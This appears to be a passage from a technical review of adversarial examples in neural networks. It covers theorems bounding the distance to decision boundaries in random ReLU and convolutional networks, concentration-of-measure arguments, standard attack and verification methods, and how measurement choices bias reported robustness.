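ReLU networks have no useful second derivative because their gradient is constant until a neuron switches on or off, and then it jumps. As a rough estimate for one wide hidden layer at n = 784, a step of length 1 in a direction chosen in advance turns the input by an angle of about 1/28. This switches about 1.1% of the neurons and changes the gradient by about 15% of its norm, well below the 50% that the lemma allows. The full proof has to cover every step in the ball, including steps so short that the jumps matter individually.

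### The typical distance in a ReLU network

For fully connected ReLU networks without biases, one can work out the whole distribution of |φ(x)|/‖∇φ(x)‖ using results from *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021).

The proofs start from the identity φ(x) = ∇φ(x)·x. Each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so once the on/off pattern at x is fixed, the network multiplies x by a product of matrices, and that product is the gradient.

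They also show that the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever x is. Reversing the signs of all the weights that lead into a neuron flips it between on and off but does not change the distribution of those weights. Replacing the on/off pattern with independent coin tosses therefore leaves the gradient's distribution unchanged. The first weight matrix is then independent of the pattern, and because it is Gaussian, it has no preferred direction.

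Dividing the identity by ‖∇φ(x)‖ gives the component of x along a uniformly random direction. In high dimension this component is close to Gaussian, so

|φ(x)| / ‖∇φ(x)‖ ≈ ‖x‖·|g|/√n, with g a standard Gaussian variable.

Bartlett and colleagues use their lemma only to bound the output and the gradient, but this formula follows directly from it. The formula is the same as for a random linear classifier, with a median of 0.674‖x‖/√n, and does not depend on the network's depth or layer widths.

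| Share of random networks with a smaller distance | Relative distance at n = 784 | Relative distance at n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

Since |g| has a half-normal distribution, the share of networks with the boundary within a small relative distance r is approximately linear in r, at about 0.80·r√n. The boundary is within a relative distance of 1% in 22% of networks at n = 784 and 42% at n = 3,072. The linear formula gives a slightly high 44% at n = 3,072.

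In the Gaussian process limit, a similar calculation covers biases and other activation functions. For an input of length √n, the output is √Q g, where g is a standard Gaussian variable, and the gradient norm is about √(Q F′(1)). The distance to the boundary, relative to the input's length, is therefore about |g|/√(n F′(1)). Biases in a ReLU network lower F′(1), which increases this distance by a constant factor.

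The gradient step is also small relative to x in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The entries of a uniformly random direction are approximately independent Gaussian variables, so a step of ℓ2 length c has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8c√n and an ℓ∞ norm of about c√(2 ln n/n). If every entry of x is 1 or −1, the step's size relative to x is about 0.8c/√n in ℓ1, c/√n in ℓ2 and c√(2 ln n/n) in ℓ∞. These sizes match the lower bounds in all three norms, up to logarithmic factors.

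This assumes that the network is close enough to linear for |φ(x)|/‖∇φ(x)‖ to be the actual distance to the decision boundary. The theorems either establish when that is true or prove in another way that the boundary is nearby.

### From narrowing layers to any width

An early result of this type, in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), concerns changes to only a few entries of the input, with no limit on the size of each change. Such a guarantee is weak because the changes may take the input outside its valid range. For example, suppose a linear classifier has n input entries, weights of size at most 1/√n, and an output of 1. Bringing the output to zero by changing a single entry requires a change of at least √n, which is 28 for n = 784, even if valid entries lie between −1 and 1.

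In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind for Euclidean length. Their networks have layers that are each much narrower than the one before. They show that the gradient never becomes small near the input x, which is a weaker condition than near-linearity. A random matrix with many more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a region that contains a ball of some constant radius c, even when only a fixed fraction of the columns is left. Switching neurons off amounts to deleting columns from the next matrix, so the gradient norm stays above cᵗ, where t is the number of layers, as long as enough neurons stay on.

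Daniely and Schacham follow the gradient from x along a path that may curve. After a length of about √(ln n)/cᵗ, the output has changed by more than √(ln n), which exceeds its likely size at x, so the label has flipped. The argument introduces a factor of √(ln n) into the distance. It uses randomness only to guarantee the property of the matrices, so it also applies to any other weights with that property. Layers with equal input and output widths generally lack it.

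Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary. *A single gradient step* confirmed this for networks with one hidden layer that is wider than the input, and replaced the curved path with one straight step. With probability 1 − γ, a step of length C√(ln(1/γ)) is enough. One would expect this form from the half-normal distribution, whose upper tail falls off like a Gaussian.

The paper also notes that for ReLU the same direction works for every input. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, half of the network's output is a linear function of x, with the same gradient everywhere. In a wide network, this fixed direction makes an angle of about 45° with the gradient at any given x, so a step along it has to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

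These theorems describe what happens as n grows, and their conditions can be impossible to meet at the size of real images. For ReLU, the width k must be at least C₁n ln²n, and n/ln n must be at least C₂ ln⁴k·ln(1/γ). The constants are unspecified, but if they and ln(1/γ) all equal 1, then at n = 784 the first condition requires at least 35,000 hidden neurons and the second allows at most 27.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They compare the gradients at x and at a nearby point y one layer at a time, so each layer contributes a term for the neurons that switch on or off between the two points. To bound these terms for every y in a ball, they check a fine grid of points, whose size grows exponentially with the dimension it covers. After a narrow layer, the image of the ball has no more dimensions than that layer has neurons. They call a layer a bottleneck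 if it is narrower than all those before it, and they start a new, smaller grid at each bottleneck to take advantage of the lower dimension.

The narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, also determines the radius of the ball in which the network is nearly linear. For an input of length √n, this radius is about the square root of the narrowest width, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the narrowest width exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest, and for a single hidden layer that power is 240. At n = 784 this would require a width of at least 10¹⁹⁷, so the proof does not apply to any MNIST network. The large exponent surely comes more from the method of proof than from the networks themselves.

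Earlier proofs did not cover exponentially wide layers or the Gaussian process limit. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* removed this restriction on width. The proof splits each first-layer weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. The first-layer neurons' outputs at x depend only on the part along x. The perpendicular part is independent of the part along x, so the proof can treat it as freshly drawn even when everything the network computes at x is known. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is then exactly a small multiple of x plus a Gaussian vector perpendicular to x. The same split also gives the joint distribution of the network's outputs before and after a gradient step.

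The proof only needs φ to be nearly linear along the one line that the step follows. It allows any widths that grow without limit as n does, and activation functions whose derivative has jumps or grows as fast as a polynomial. The probability of success tends to one if the step length grows with n, however slowly, but the general theorem does not give a rate. The paper gives explicit probabilities only for networks with one hidden layer and an activation of bounded slope.

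This is the upper bound that can be combined with the lower bound by De Palma and colleagues, because both cover infinitely wide networks. Together they show that, for fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth, the typical relative ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

### Very deep networks

The depth has to stay fixed because a random ReLU network with enough layers gives almost the same output everywhere, as Bartlett and colleagues also proved. Their theorem requires at least n³ layers, with widths that are a large power of n and the depth. With probability at least 0.9, the outputs on any two inputs of equal length then differ by at most a fraction C√(ln n/n) of their size. When n is large enough, all inputs have the same label, so there is no decision boundary.

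This follows from how ReLU layers change correlations. For two unrelated inputs, the correlation is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as depth increases.

The formula ‖x‖·|g|/√n fails completely in such a network. Its derivation applies at every depth, so it would still predict the same median distance. The gradient at x is large compared with the output, as in a shallow network, but it changes so quickly from point to point that following it does not lead to the boundary. A small ratio |φ(x)|/‖∇φ(x)‖ therefore does not prove that a boundary is nearby, and one has to take the step and check whether the label changes.

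For n = 784, n³ is about 480 million layers, far more than practical networks have. The behavior at intermediate depths is less clear, and Bartlett and colleagues say that they do not know how the sensitivity falls as the depth grows. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* points out that only one label ever occurs in the very deep example. If a deep network gave each label to a fair share of a sphere, geometry alone would guarantee nearby adversarial examples, though a single gradient step might no longer find them.

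### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so it has much less randomness than a fully connected layer. A 3 × 3 filter that maps three channels to three channels has 81 weights. The matrix that represents this layer acting on a 32 × 32 colour image has more than nine million entries, each of which is either zero or a copy of one of those 81 weights. The proofs for fully connected layers rely on independent entries, so they do not apply to convolutional layers.

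Daniely (2025) used symmetry in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. Each position of the input holds a list of c channel values, and the proof applies the same rotation to all these lists. Rotations don't change the distribution of the first layer's weights, so the output has the same distribution for the original and rotated inputs. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, then reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. At least half of all rotations then give an output that is zero or positive, and at least half give one that is zero or negative. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set that contains half of them, so a slight rotation of the channels is enough to change the label.

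With odd activations, the later layers can have any width and depth. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), either the output is exactly zero or the relative ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is at most τ/√(c − 2), where c is the number of input channels at each position. The bound can be smaller still when the vectors of channel values at different positions point in different directions. A fully connected network corresponds to a single position with c = n. At the realistic input size n = 784 and a probability of one half, the theorem gives an explicit bound of 24% of the input's norm, which is ten times the median distance for a random linear classifier.

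For convolutional networks, c is the number of channels, not the number of pixels. MNIST images have one channel and CIFAR-10 images have three, which is far too few for the theorem to be useful. Daniely's second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth and requires the number of channels to grow faster than the logarithm of the input dimension. Neither theorem gives a method for finding the adversarial example.

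Daniely and Mehalel proved the full 1/√n bound, where n is now the total number of input values, and showed that a single gradient step is enough to flip the label. They proved the same three facts as for fully connected networks, and the label flips for the same reason.

The new part of the proof is a bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. A Fourier transform splits the layer into separate blocks, one for each spatial frequency. Each block has a dimension of at most twice the number of channels and behaves much like an ordinary random matrix. Because the bound has to hold for all frequencies at once, the number of channels must be at least on the order of the logarithm of the number of positions.

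The theorem requires a fixed depth and an activation function with a continuous second derivative. This excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the theorem holds for ReLU too. The number of channels also can't grow much from layer to layer, whereas image classifiers typically turn three colour channels into dozens in their first layer. No upper-bound theorem so far covers a ReLU network with skip connections and pooling, like the residual network in De Palma and colleagues' experiments.

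### Bounds for any classifier on spread-out data

To match their lower bound, De Palma and colleagues cite four papers from 2018 and 2019 as proof that a relative change of order 1/√n is enough to produce an adversarial example whenever the classification error is not zero. Those papers make strong assumptions about the data but none about the network.

The idea is easiest to see on a sphere of radius 1. If a set covers half of the sphere, the points within distance ε of it cover all but a fraction 0.63·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). At n = 784 and ε = 0.1, this leaves out 1.2% of the sphere. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. It follows from an isoperimetric inequality, according to which, among sets that cover half of the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest points nearby.

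Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to the points a classifier gets wrong. Their data lie uniformly on two concentric spheres, one for each class. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

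They also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points, with n = 500. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Under the theorem, the average distance can be at most 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so the trained network was not far from the best possible.

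On uniform data, near-linear random networks also keep points nearly as far from the decision boundary as possible. No classifier that splits the sphere equally between two labels keeps points farther from its boundary than a flat cut through the centre does. The distance from a random point to that cut is distributed as ‖x‖·|g|/√n, the same distribution as for random ReLU networks.

For a random fully connected network, the distance to the decision boundary has the same distribution for a fixed image as for a uniformly random image of the same length. This is because rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weights, and rotation does not change the distribution of those weights. The assumption of uniform data is therefore less restrictive than it looks. Daniely's proof uses the same symmetry. Training breaks the symmetry, so this argument does not extend to trained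 networks.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to describe images more realistically. They assume that a smooth function g turns a Gaussian vector z with k entries into an image, as an image generator does. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images, then at least 80% of images are within 2L of a decision boundary. This holds even if the classifier makes no errors. After rescaling so that a typical image has the same norm as z, 2L is a relative distance of about 2L/√k. The dimension in this bound is k, not the number of pixels.

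With k = 100 and a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a quarter of images lie within 10% of their norm from the boundary. On a standard trained network, Fawzi and colleagues found a quarter of images within 0.023% of their norm. This is consistent with the bound, but the bound doesn't explain why the measured distance is more than 400 times smaller.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, also allow perfect classifiers. They treat images as points in a cube, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U. If the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube's volume, then a random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

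1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 (uniformly random pixels) and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. But U can be enormous. If each of 784 pixels varied independently over only half of its range, the class would occupy a fraction 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube. U would then be 2⁷⁸⁴, and the bound would be uninformative until ε reached about 13. A uniformly random image of this size has a norm of only 16. Raising n does not help, because the required ε and the norm both grow as √n.

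The result in the fourth paper, by Mahloujifar and colleagues, applies only to classifiers that make some errors. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), it covers all data distributions with strong enough concentration. Examples are the uniform distribution on the cube and Lévy families, in which concentration becomes stronger as the dimension rises.

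Real images may not be spread out in this way. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* objects that natural images could all lie near the centre of a high-dimensional region, even though most of the region's points lie near its edge. Pal and colleagues, whose work Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise, proved that a classifier can be robust only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. Localisation violates the assumption behind the concentration bounds, but it isn't enough on its own to make a robust classifier possible.

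Daniely and Schacham are more interested in adversarial examples that occur even though a robust classifier exists. Humans recognise natural images without being fooled by tiny changes, so a robust classifier presumably exists for them, and a theorem that rules one out cannot apply to them. Daniely and Schacham's result holds for any distribution of inputs, and it shows that the adversarial examples come from the network rather than the data.

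Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes, which changed the dimension but not the subject matter. They found that as the resolution rose, the classes became more localised and their volume fell exponentially. The concentration bounds therefore become weak in high dimension, where they were expected to be strongest.

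## How the distance is measured, and what measurements on random networks show

Checking the theorems on random networks requires finding the distance from a particular input to the decision boundary of a particular network. No simple formula gives this distance when the network has hidden layers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network produce a certain output is NP-complete. Every known exact method can therefore take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

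Researchers bound the distance from two sides. An attack searches for a small change to the input that flips the label, and the length of any such change it finds is an upper bound. Verification proves that no change below a certain size flips the label, which gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the distance is known exactly. Almost all measurements on random networks come from attacks alone.

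### How attacks search

For strings of bits, De Palma and colleagues used a greedy search in 2018. It computes the output for each of the n strings one flip away, keeps the flip that moves the output furthest towards zero, and repeats from the new string until the output changes sign. At n = 784, a search that ends after five flips takes about 3,900 evaluations of the network, far fewer than an exhaustive search would need. In a linear classifier the effects of the flips add up, so the greedy choice is optimal. With hidden layers, two flips might change the output little separately but a lot together, and a greedy search could miss them.

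DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the distance formula for linear classifiers repeatedly. At the current point x it treats the network as linear and projects x onto the boundary of that linear approximation:

r = −φ(x)·∇φ(x) / ‖∇φ(x)‖²

DeepFool then recomputes φ and its gradient at x + r, and repeats the step until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With ten classes, DeepFool does the same calculation for the difference between the current label's output and each of the other nine outputs, and steps towards the closest of the nine approximate boundaries. For a linear classifier, the first step is exact, apart from the added 2%.

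The formula can be quite inaccurate when the boundary is curved. For example, the boundary of φ(u, v) = u² + 4v² − 4 is an ellipse 4 wide and 2 high. At the starting point (1, 0), the output is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the formula gives a step of 1.5 to the right. The output at (2.5, 0) is 2.25, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops without searching for a shorter step. The boundary along that line is 1 away from the start, and the nearest boundary point, at about (1.33, 0.75), is about 0.82 away.

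Carlini and Wagner's attack, also from 2017, puts the length of the change into the quantity it minimises:

‖r‖₂² + c · max(0, m(x + r))

Here m is the margin, the original label's output minus the largest other output. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the label changes, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the first term. In the linear example with w = (3, 4) and an output of 5, the two terms add up to s² + c(5 − 5s) for a change of length s towards the boundary. For c below 0.4, this sum is smallest at s = 2.5c, so at c = 0.2 the optimum is halfway to the boundary. For c of 0.4 or more, the optimum is on the boundary, at s = 1.

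With a very large c, the minimisation depends almost only on the label, and the optimiser jumps back and forth across the boundary without shortening r, even though any large c would work in principle. The attack therefore repeats the whole minimisation with different values of c to find the smallest one that works. It also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. The attack is slow, with a usual default of 10,000 steps for each value of c.

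DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues published in 2019, drops the penalty and adjusts the length of the change directly. It keeps a current radius and repeats four operations:

1. If the current point already has another label, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss, and rescale it so that only its direction matters.
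3. Add a step in that direction to the current change.
4. Rescale the change to the new radius, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

The point stays near the boundary and moves along it towards places where a smaller radius is enough, while the step size gradually falls. The attack returns the shortest successful change it found. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) extends the idea to other norms. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, based a similar attack on FMN's rule, which shrinks the radius towards the length of the shortest successful change so far after a success and increases it after a failure.

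In the ellipse example, DDN would reduce DeepFool's distance of 1.5 only to about 1. The gradient has no vertical component on the horizontal axis, so a search that starts there and only follows gradients stays on the axis. A search that started slightly off the axis would find the shorter distance of 0.82. Careful evaluations therefore restart attacks from several random points.

### Verification and exact methods

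Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake turned the search for the nearest label change into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's input t lies between bounds L < 0 and U > 0. Its output y = max(0, t) then satisfies four linear inequalities with one binary variable a:

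y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ t − L·(1 − a)

If a = 1, these constraints force y = t, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. Once every neuron is written this way, a standard solver can find the smallest change to the input that gives a different label. A neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the search region needs no binary variable, so the difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons can switch.

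The on/off patterns divide the input space into regions with flat sides, and the decision boundary is flat within each region. GeoCert (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) starts in the region that contains x and keeps a list of the walls and pieces of the decision boundary it has found, sorted by distance from x. It repeatedly takes the nearest wall and explores the region behind it, until the nearest item on the list is a piece of the decision boundary. The distance to that piece is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary.

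An exact search would have to explore a very large number of regions even in a small random network. In a network with 784 inputs and a first hidden layer of 100 neurons without biases, each of these neurons switches where w·x = 0, so the distance from the input to its switching plane has the same distribution as the boundary distance of a random linear classifier. About half of the 100 neurons therefore switch within the median boundary distance. If their planes are treated as perpendicular, which is nearly true in high dimension, they cut the ball of that radius around the input into more than a billion regions. This count covers only the first layer of a tiny network. The residual network in the 2021 experiments of De Palma and colleagues has about 115,000 ReLUs for a 32 × 32 image, so an exact search of it is far from feasible.

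Current verifiers give a lower bound when they can't find the exact distance. α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2024, replaces the ReLU of each neuron that might switch with two straight lines, one above it and one below. The verifier can then quickly compute a lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. If this bound is positive, no label change exists in the ball. If it is negative, the verifier splits the problem in two, with one uncertain neuron on in one half and off in the other, and bounds the margin in each half. The largest radius at which the proof succeeds is a lower bound on the distance.

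### How far attacks miss the best known distance

When exact distances are unavailable, the best reference is the smallest change that any attack has found. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Each attack could query the network at most 2,000 times per image, counting both evaluations and gradient computations. For each image, *AttackBench* records the smallest distance that any attack found.

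An attack's score measures how close it comes to these best distances d\*. Let D be the largest d\* over the images that the network classifies correctly. The score is the average of D − d divided by the average of D − d\*, where d is the attack's distance, capped at D. A perfect attack scores 100%. The percentage error in an attack's distances can be larger than the score suggests. If the best distances average 30% of D, an attack whose distances are all 10% too long still scores about 96%.

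These are the scores in ℓ2 on the five CIFAR-10 networks, for the versions of three attacks in Foolbox, a widely used software library:

| Network | DDN | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 96% | 67% |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 97% | 94% | 50% |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 98% | 77% | 27% |
| Training for certified robustness | 89% | 58% | 58% |
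| Defence that obscures the gradient | 83% | 67% | 1% |

Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has altered. On the ordinary network, DDN and the Carlini–Wagner attack come close to the best known distance, but DeepFool does not. If the best distances again average 30% of D, DeepFool's score of 67% means that its distances are roughly three-quarters longer than the best known ones.

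Results also depend on the attack's implementation. On the ordinary network, the original FMN code scored 98% in ℓ2, while the Foolbox version of the same attack scored 66%. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including some that made attacks crash. A paper that names its attack but not the implementation therefore omits information readers need to judge its measurements.

Combining attacks helps because they fail on different images. Scionis and colleagues tested this on 30 networks built to resist attacks, with 1,000 images each. They divided a fixed number of queries among several attacks to get as close as possible to the best distances in their pool. With 12,000 queries per image, the combination scored on average 98.9% in ℓ1 and 99.6% in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on 13 networks not used to choose it. In ℓ2, about 8,700 of the 12,000 queries went to repeated attempts, either random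 restarts or runs aimed at one particular wrong class.

A score near 100% shows only that the attack agrees with the best attack in the pool, and all of them could miss the same nearby boundary. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses only gradient-based attacks in its pool and warns that the pool does not evaluate networks with obscured gradients faithfully.

### Choices that change the number

Two groups could run equally good attacks on the same network and still report different distances. A random linear classifier shows how large the differences can be. For this classifier the relative ℓ2 distance is |Z|/√n with Z a standard Gaussian variable, so one can work out the effect of each choice:

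| Choice | Effect on the reported ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| Mean instead of median | 18% higher |
| Ten classes instead of two (mean) | 52% lower |
| A random 10% of inputs count as misclassified, with distance zero (median) | 13% lower |
| The attack fails on the farthest 10% of inputs, which are dropped (median) | 11% lower |
| Pixels must stay in [0,1] and 80% of them are at 0 | 29% higher |

The number of classes has the largest effect. A ten-class network has nine boundaries around each input, and the boundary distance is the distance to the nearest one. In the random linear case, this distance is the gap between the two largest of ten independent Gaussian outputs, divided by √2. It averages 0.38/√n, compared with 0.80/√n for two classes. Measurements on ordinary ten-class classifiers therefore can't be compared directly with the two-class theory, even if training did not change the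 distance.

The attack used by Scionis and colleagues tries to move the network's output away from the correct label, so an image that the network already misclassifies needs no change. The theory starts from the label the network assigns, whether or not it is correct. De Palma and colleagues attacked that label in both random and trained networks in 2021, so the two sets of numbers are comparable in this respect.

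When an attack fails, there is no distance to record. Leaving out the inputs on which attacks fail lowers the average distance if those inputs tend to be farther from the boundary than the rest. Counting their distances as infinite makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail.

The limit on pixel values matters most for MNIST, where it lengthens the distance to the boundary. A blank pixel at 0 can only become brighter, so about half of the blank pixels cannot change in the direction that would bring the image closer to the boundary, and the rest must change more. The limit barely changes the distance for uniformly random images, because few of their pixels are near a limit and an ℓ2 attack changes each pixel by less than 1% of its range on average.

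In ℓ1, limiting pixels to their valid range matters even for random images. Without limits, the smallest ℓ1 change that crosses the boundary of a random linear classifier at n = 3,072 alters a single pixel, by a median of about 5.8, which is impossible if the pixel's whole range is 1. With the limits, the attack has to push about 14 pixels to the end of their range, rather like flipping bits, for a total change of about 6.9.

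Results in one norm are also a poor guide to results in the others. The CIFAR-10 network that Scionis and colleagues ranked first of 20 in ℓ∞ came 16th in ℓ2.

### Why attack quality can bias a comparison

If an attack overestimated every distance by 20%, the ratio of trained to random distances would still be right, but the error can differ between the two kinds of network. Suppose an attack's distances are 2% too high on random networks and 40% too high on trained ones. If training halved the distance, the measured ratio would be 0.5 × 1.40/1.02, or about 0.69, and the effect would look much smaller than it is. If training didn't change the distance, the boundary would seem to have moved 37% farther away.

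We can expect an error of this kind because wide random networks of moderate depth are nearly linear between the input and the boundary, and DeepFool works well when a network is nearly linear. We can't assume the same of trained networks. In AttackBench, the same attack's scores vary widely from one trained network to the next. The scores are worst on defended networks, but even on the undefended one, the distance DeepFool finds is far from the best known.

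Another possible source of bias is the loss function. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to its chosen label. In a random two-class network the two outputs might differ by 1, which gives the other label a probability of 27%. In a confident trained network they might differ by 10, which gives it a probability of 0.005%. The slope of the loss is proportional to this probability, so it is about 6,000 times smaller in the trained network, and an attack whose steps are proportional to the slope hardly moves the input. Attacks that rescale the gradient, like DDN, or work on the outputs directly, like Carlini and Wagner's, mostly avoid this problem.

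This might have affected the 2021 experiments. De Palma and colleagues attacked the raw outputs of their random networks, but their trained networks ended in a softmax layer, which turns outputs into probabilities. If the attacks on the trained networks went through that layer, the gradients guiding them were weaker, and the measured distances could be too large.

A finding that training brings the boundary closer is therefore more trustworthy than a finding that it moves the boundary away. If an attack finds shorter changes in trained networks than in random ones, and the random measurement is close to exact, then the boundary is closer after training, and a better attack on the trained network could only widen the gap. If the changes are longer in trained networks, either the boundary has moved away or the attack works less well on them. One can check by giving the attack more steps and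 restarts, adding other attacks, and seeing whether the distances for trained networks keep falling, or settle the question with a verified lower bound on those distances.

### Random networks on strings of bits

The 2018 experiments used ReLU networks with two hidden layers, each as wide as the input, and no biases. De Palma and colleagues drew a new network for every measurement, picked a random string and ran the greedy search, 1,000 times for each n. For short strings they could also search exhaustively, trying every string at distance one, then two, and so on. This gives exact distances to compare with the greedy ones:

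| n | Label changes after one flip (exhaustive / greedy) | Five or more flips needed (exhaustive / greedy) | Average flips, counting "five or more" as five (exhaustive / greedy) | Theory, √(n/(2π ln n)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.4% / 45.2% | 5.3% / 5.3% | 1.99 / 1.98 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 38.3% / 35.8% | 8.9% / 11.1% | 2.24 / 2.35 | 1.86 |
| 150 | 29.1% / 31.6% | 14.7% / 16.4% | 2.57 / 2.58 | 2.18 |

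The averages differ by 5% at most, so greedy search seems to be nearly exact at these sizes. If a single flip can change the label, greedy search always finds it on its first step, so the two methods should agree in the column for one flip. They differ there by 2.5 percentage points at n = 100 and n = 150, apparently because each method ran on its own set of random networks. With 1,000 networks each, chance produces differences of about that size. Running both searches on the same networks would have removed this variation and shown how often greedy search uses more flips than necessary.

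All the averages are about 0.4 to 0.6 flips above the theoretical value. Much of this gap is probably due to rounding. The theory treats the number of flips as continuous, but a label can only change after a whole number of flips, which adds about half a flip on average. Half a flip is a large error at n = 50 and becomes negligible as n grows.

De Palma and colleagues fitted the average distance to a multiple of √(n/ln n) and found a prefactor of 0.405. This is close to the theorem's value of 0.399, although the theorem proves only a lower bound. The averages in the table are between 0.47 and 0.56 times √(n/ln n), so the fitted value makes more sense as the rate at which the distance grows with √(n/ln n) than as the ratio between them at small n. In their plots, √n without the logarithm fits worse.

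They also grouped the strings by the size of the output, |φ(x)|. For each network size, the average number of flips rose in proportion to |φ(x)|, as the theory predicts.

With random flips, the label changed after about 0.33n flips on average, again over 1,000 networks for each n. This is a little above the heuristic n/4, and a linear classifier helps to explain the difference. Flipping its bits in random order turns the output into a Brownian path that starts at φ(x) and ends at −φ(x), when every bit has flipped. The chance that this path has not yet reached zero after a fraction t of the flips is

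½ + [arcsin(1 − 2t) − 2√(t(1 − t))] / π.

Integrating this from t = 0 to 1 gives an average of exactly n/4 flips for large n. In a ReLU network, the outputs on two strings are always at least as strongly correlated as in the linear case. By Slepian's inequality, which compares Gaussian processes with different correlations, changing the label therefore takes at least as many flips on average. Some ReLU networks give a string and its complete opposite the same label, which never happens in a linear classifier without biases.

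### Random networks on images

In 2021 De Palma and colleagues moved to real-valued inputs and measured four untrained ReLU architectures:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons;
- a plain convolutional network with four layers of 128 channels;
- a network in the style of LeNet, an early convolutional design, with four convolutional layers, two rounds of average pooling and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons;
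- a residual network with three blocks of 32, 64 and 128 channels, whose skip connections add earlier layers to later ones.

The inputs were square three-channel images of various sizes, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from [0,1]. Each network had two outputs, and the larger one gave the label. Using two outputs doesn't change the theoretical prediction, because the difference between two Gaussian outputs is also Gaussian.

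For every image size, they drew 200 random networks and attacked each one at 10 random images. For each norm, they ran several attacks from Foolbox with various settings and kept the smallest change any of them found. For ℓ2 they used DDN, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an iterated gradient step. For ℓ∞ they used three variants of the iterated gradient step, and for ℓ1 they used four attacks with rather different designs.

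For all four architectures, the median distance grew as √n in ℓ1, stayed constant in ℓ2 and fell as 1/√n in ℓ∞, so the relative distance fell as 1/√n in all three norms. De Palma and colleagues call the agreement with theory very good from about n = 100.

This result goes beyond what the theorems guarantee. The theorems assume infinitely wide layers, but these networks had layers of 100 neurons or a few dozen channels. In the fully connected network, the hidden layers were narrower than the input for most input sizes. No upper-bound theorem covers the residual or LeNet-style network, yet the attacks found label changes at the predicted scale there too.

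The measurements are less precise than 2,000 attacks per size would suggest. The cosine of the angle between two images with uniformly random pixels is about 0.75, because their pixel values average well above zero. Measurements from ten such images on the same fully connected network are therefore far from independent. The 2,000 values determine the median about as precisely as 300 independent ones would, with a standard error of about 7%. The error bars in the plots run from the 45th to the 55th percentile of the distances, or about 12% either side of the median.

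This is precise enough to distinguish √n from n or a constant, but logarithmic factors are harder to detect. Between n = 100 and n = 3,072, √n rises by a factor of 5.5 and √(n/ln n) by a factor of 4.2, and the stated agreement is only "up to logarithmic factors".

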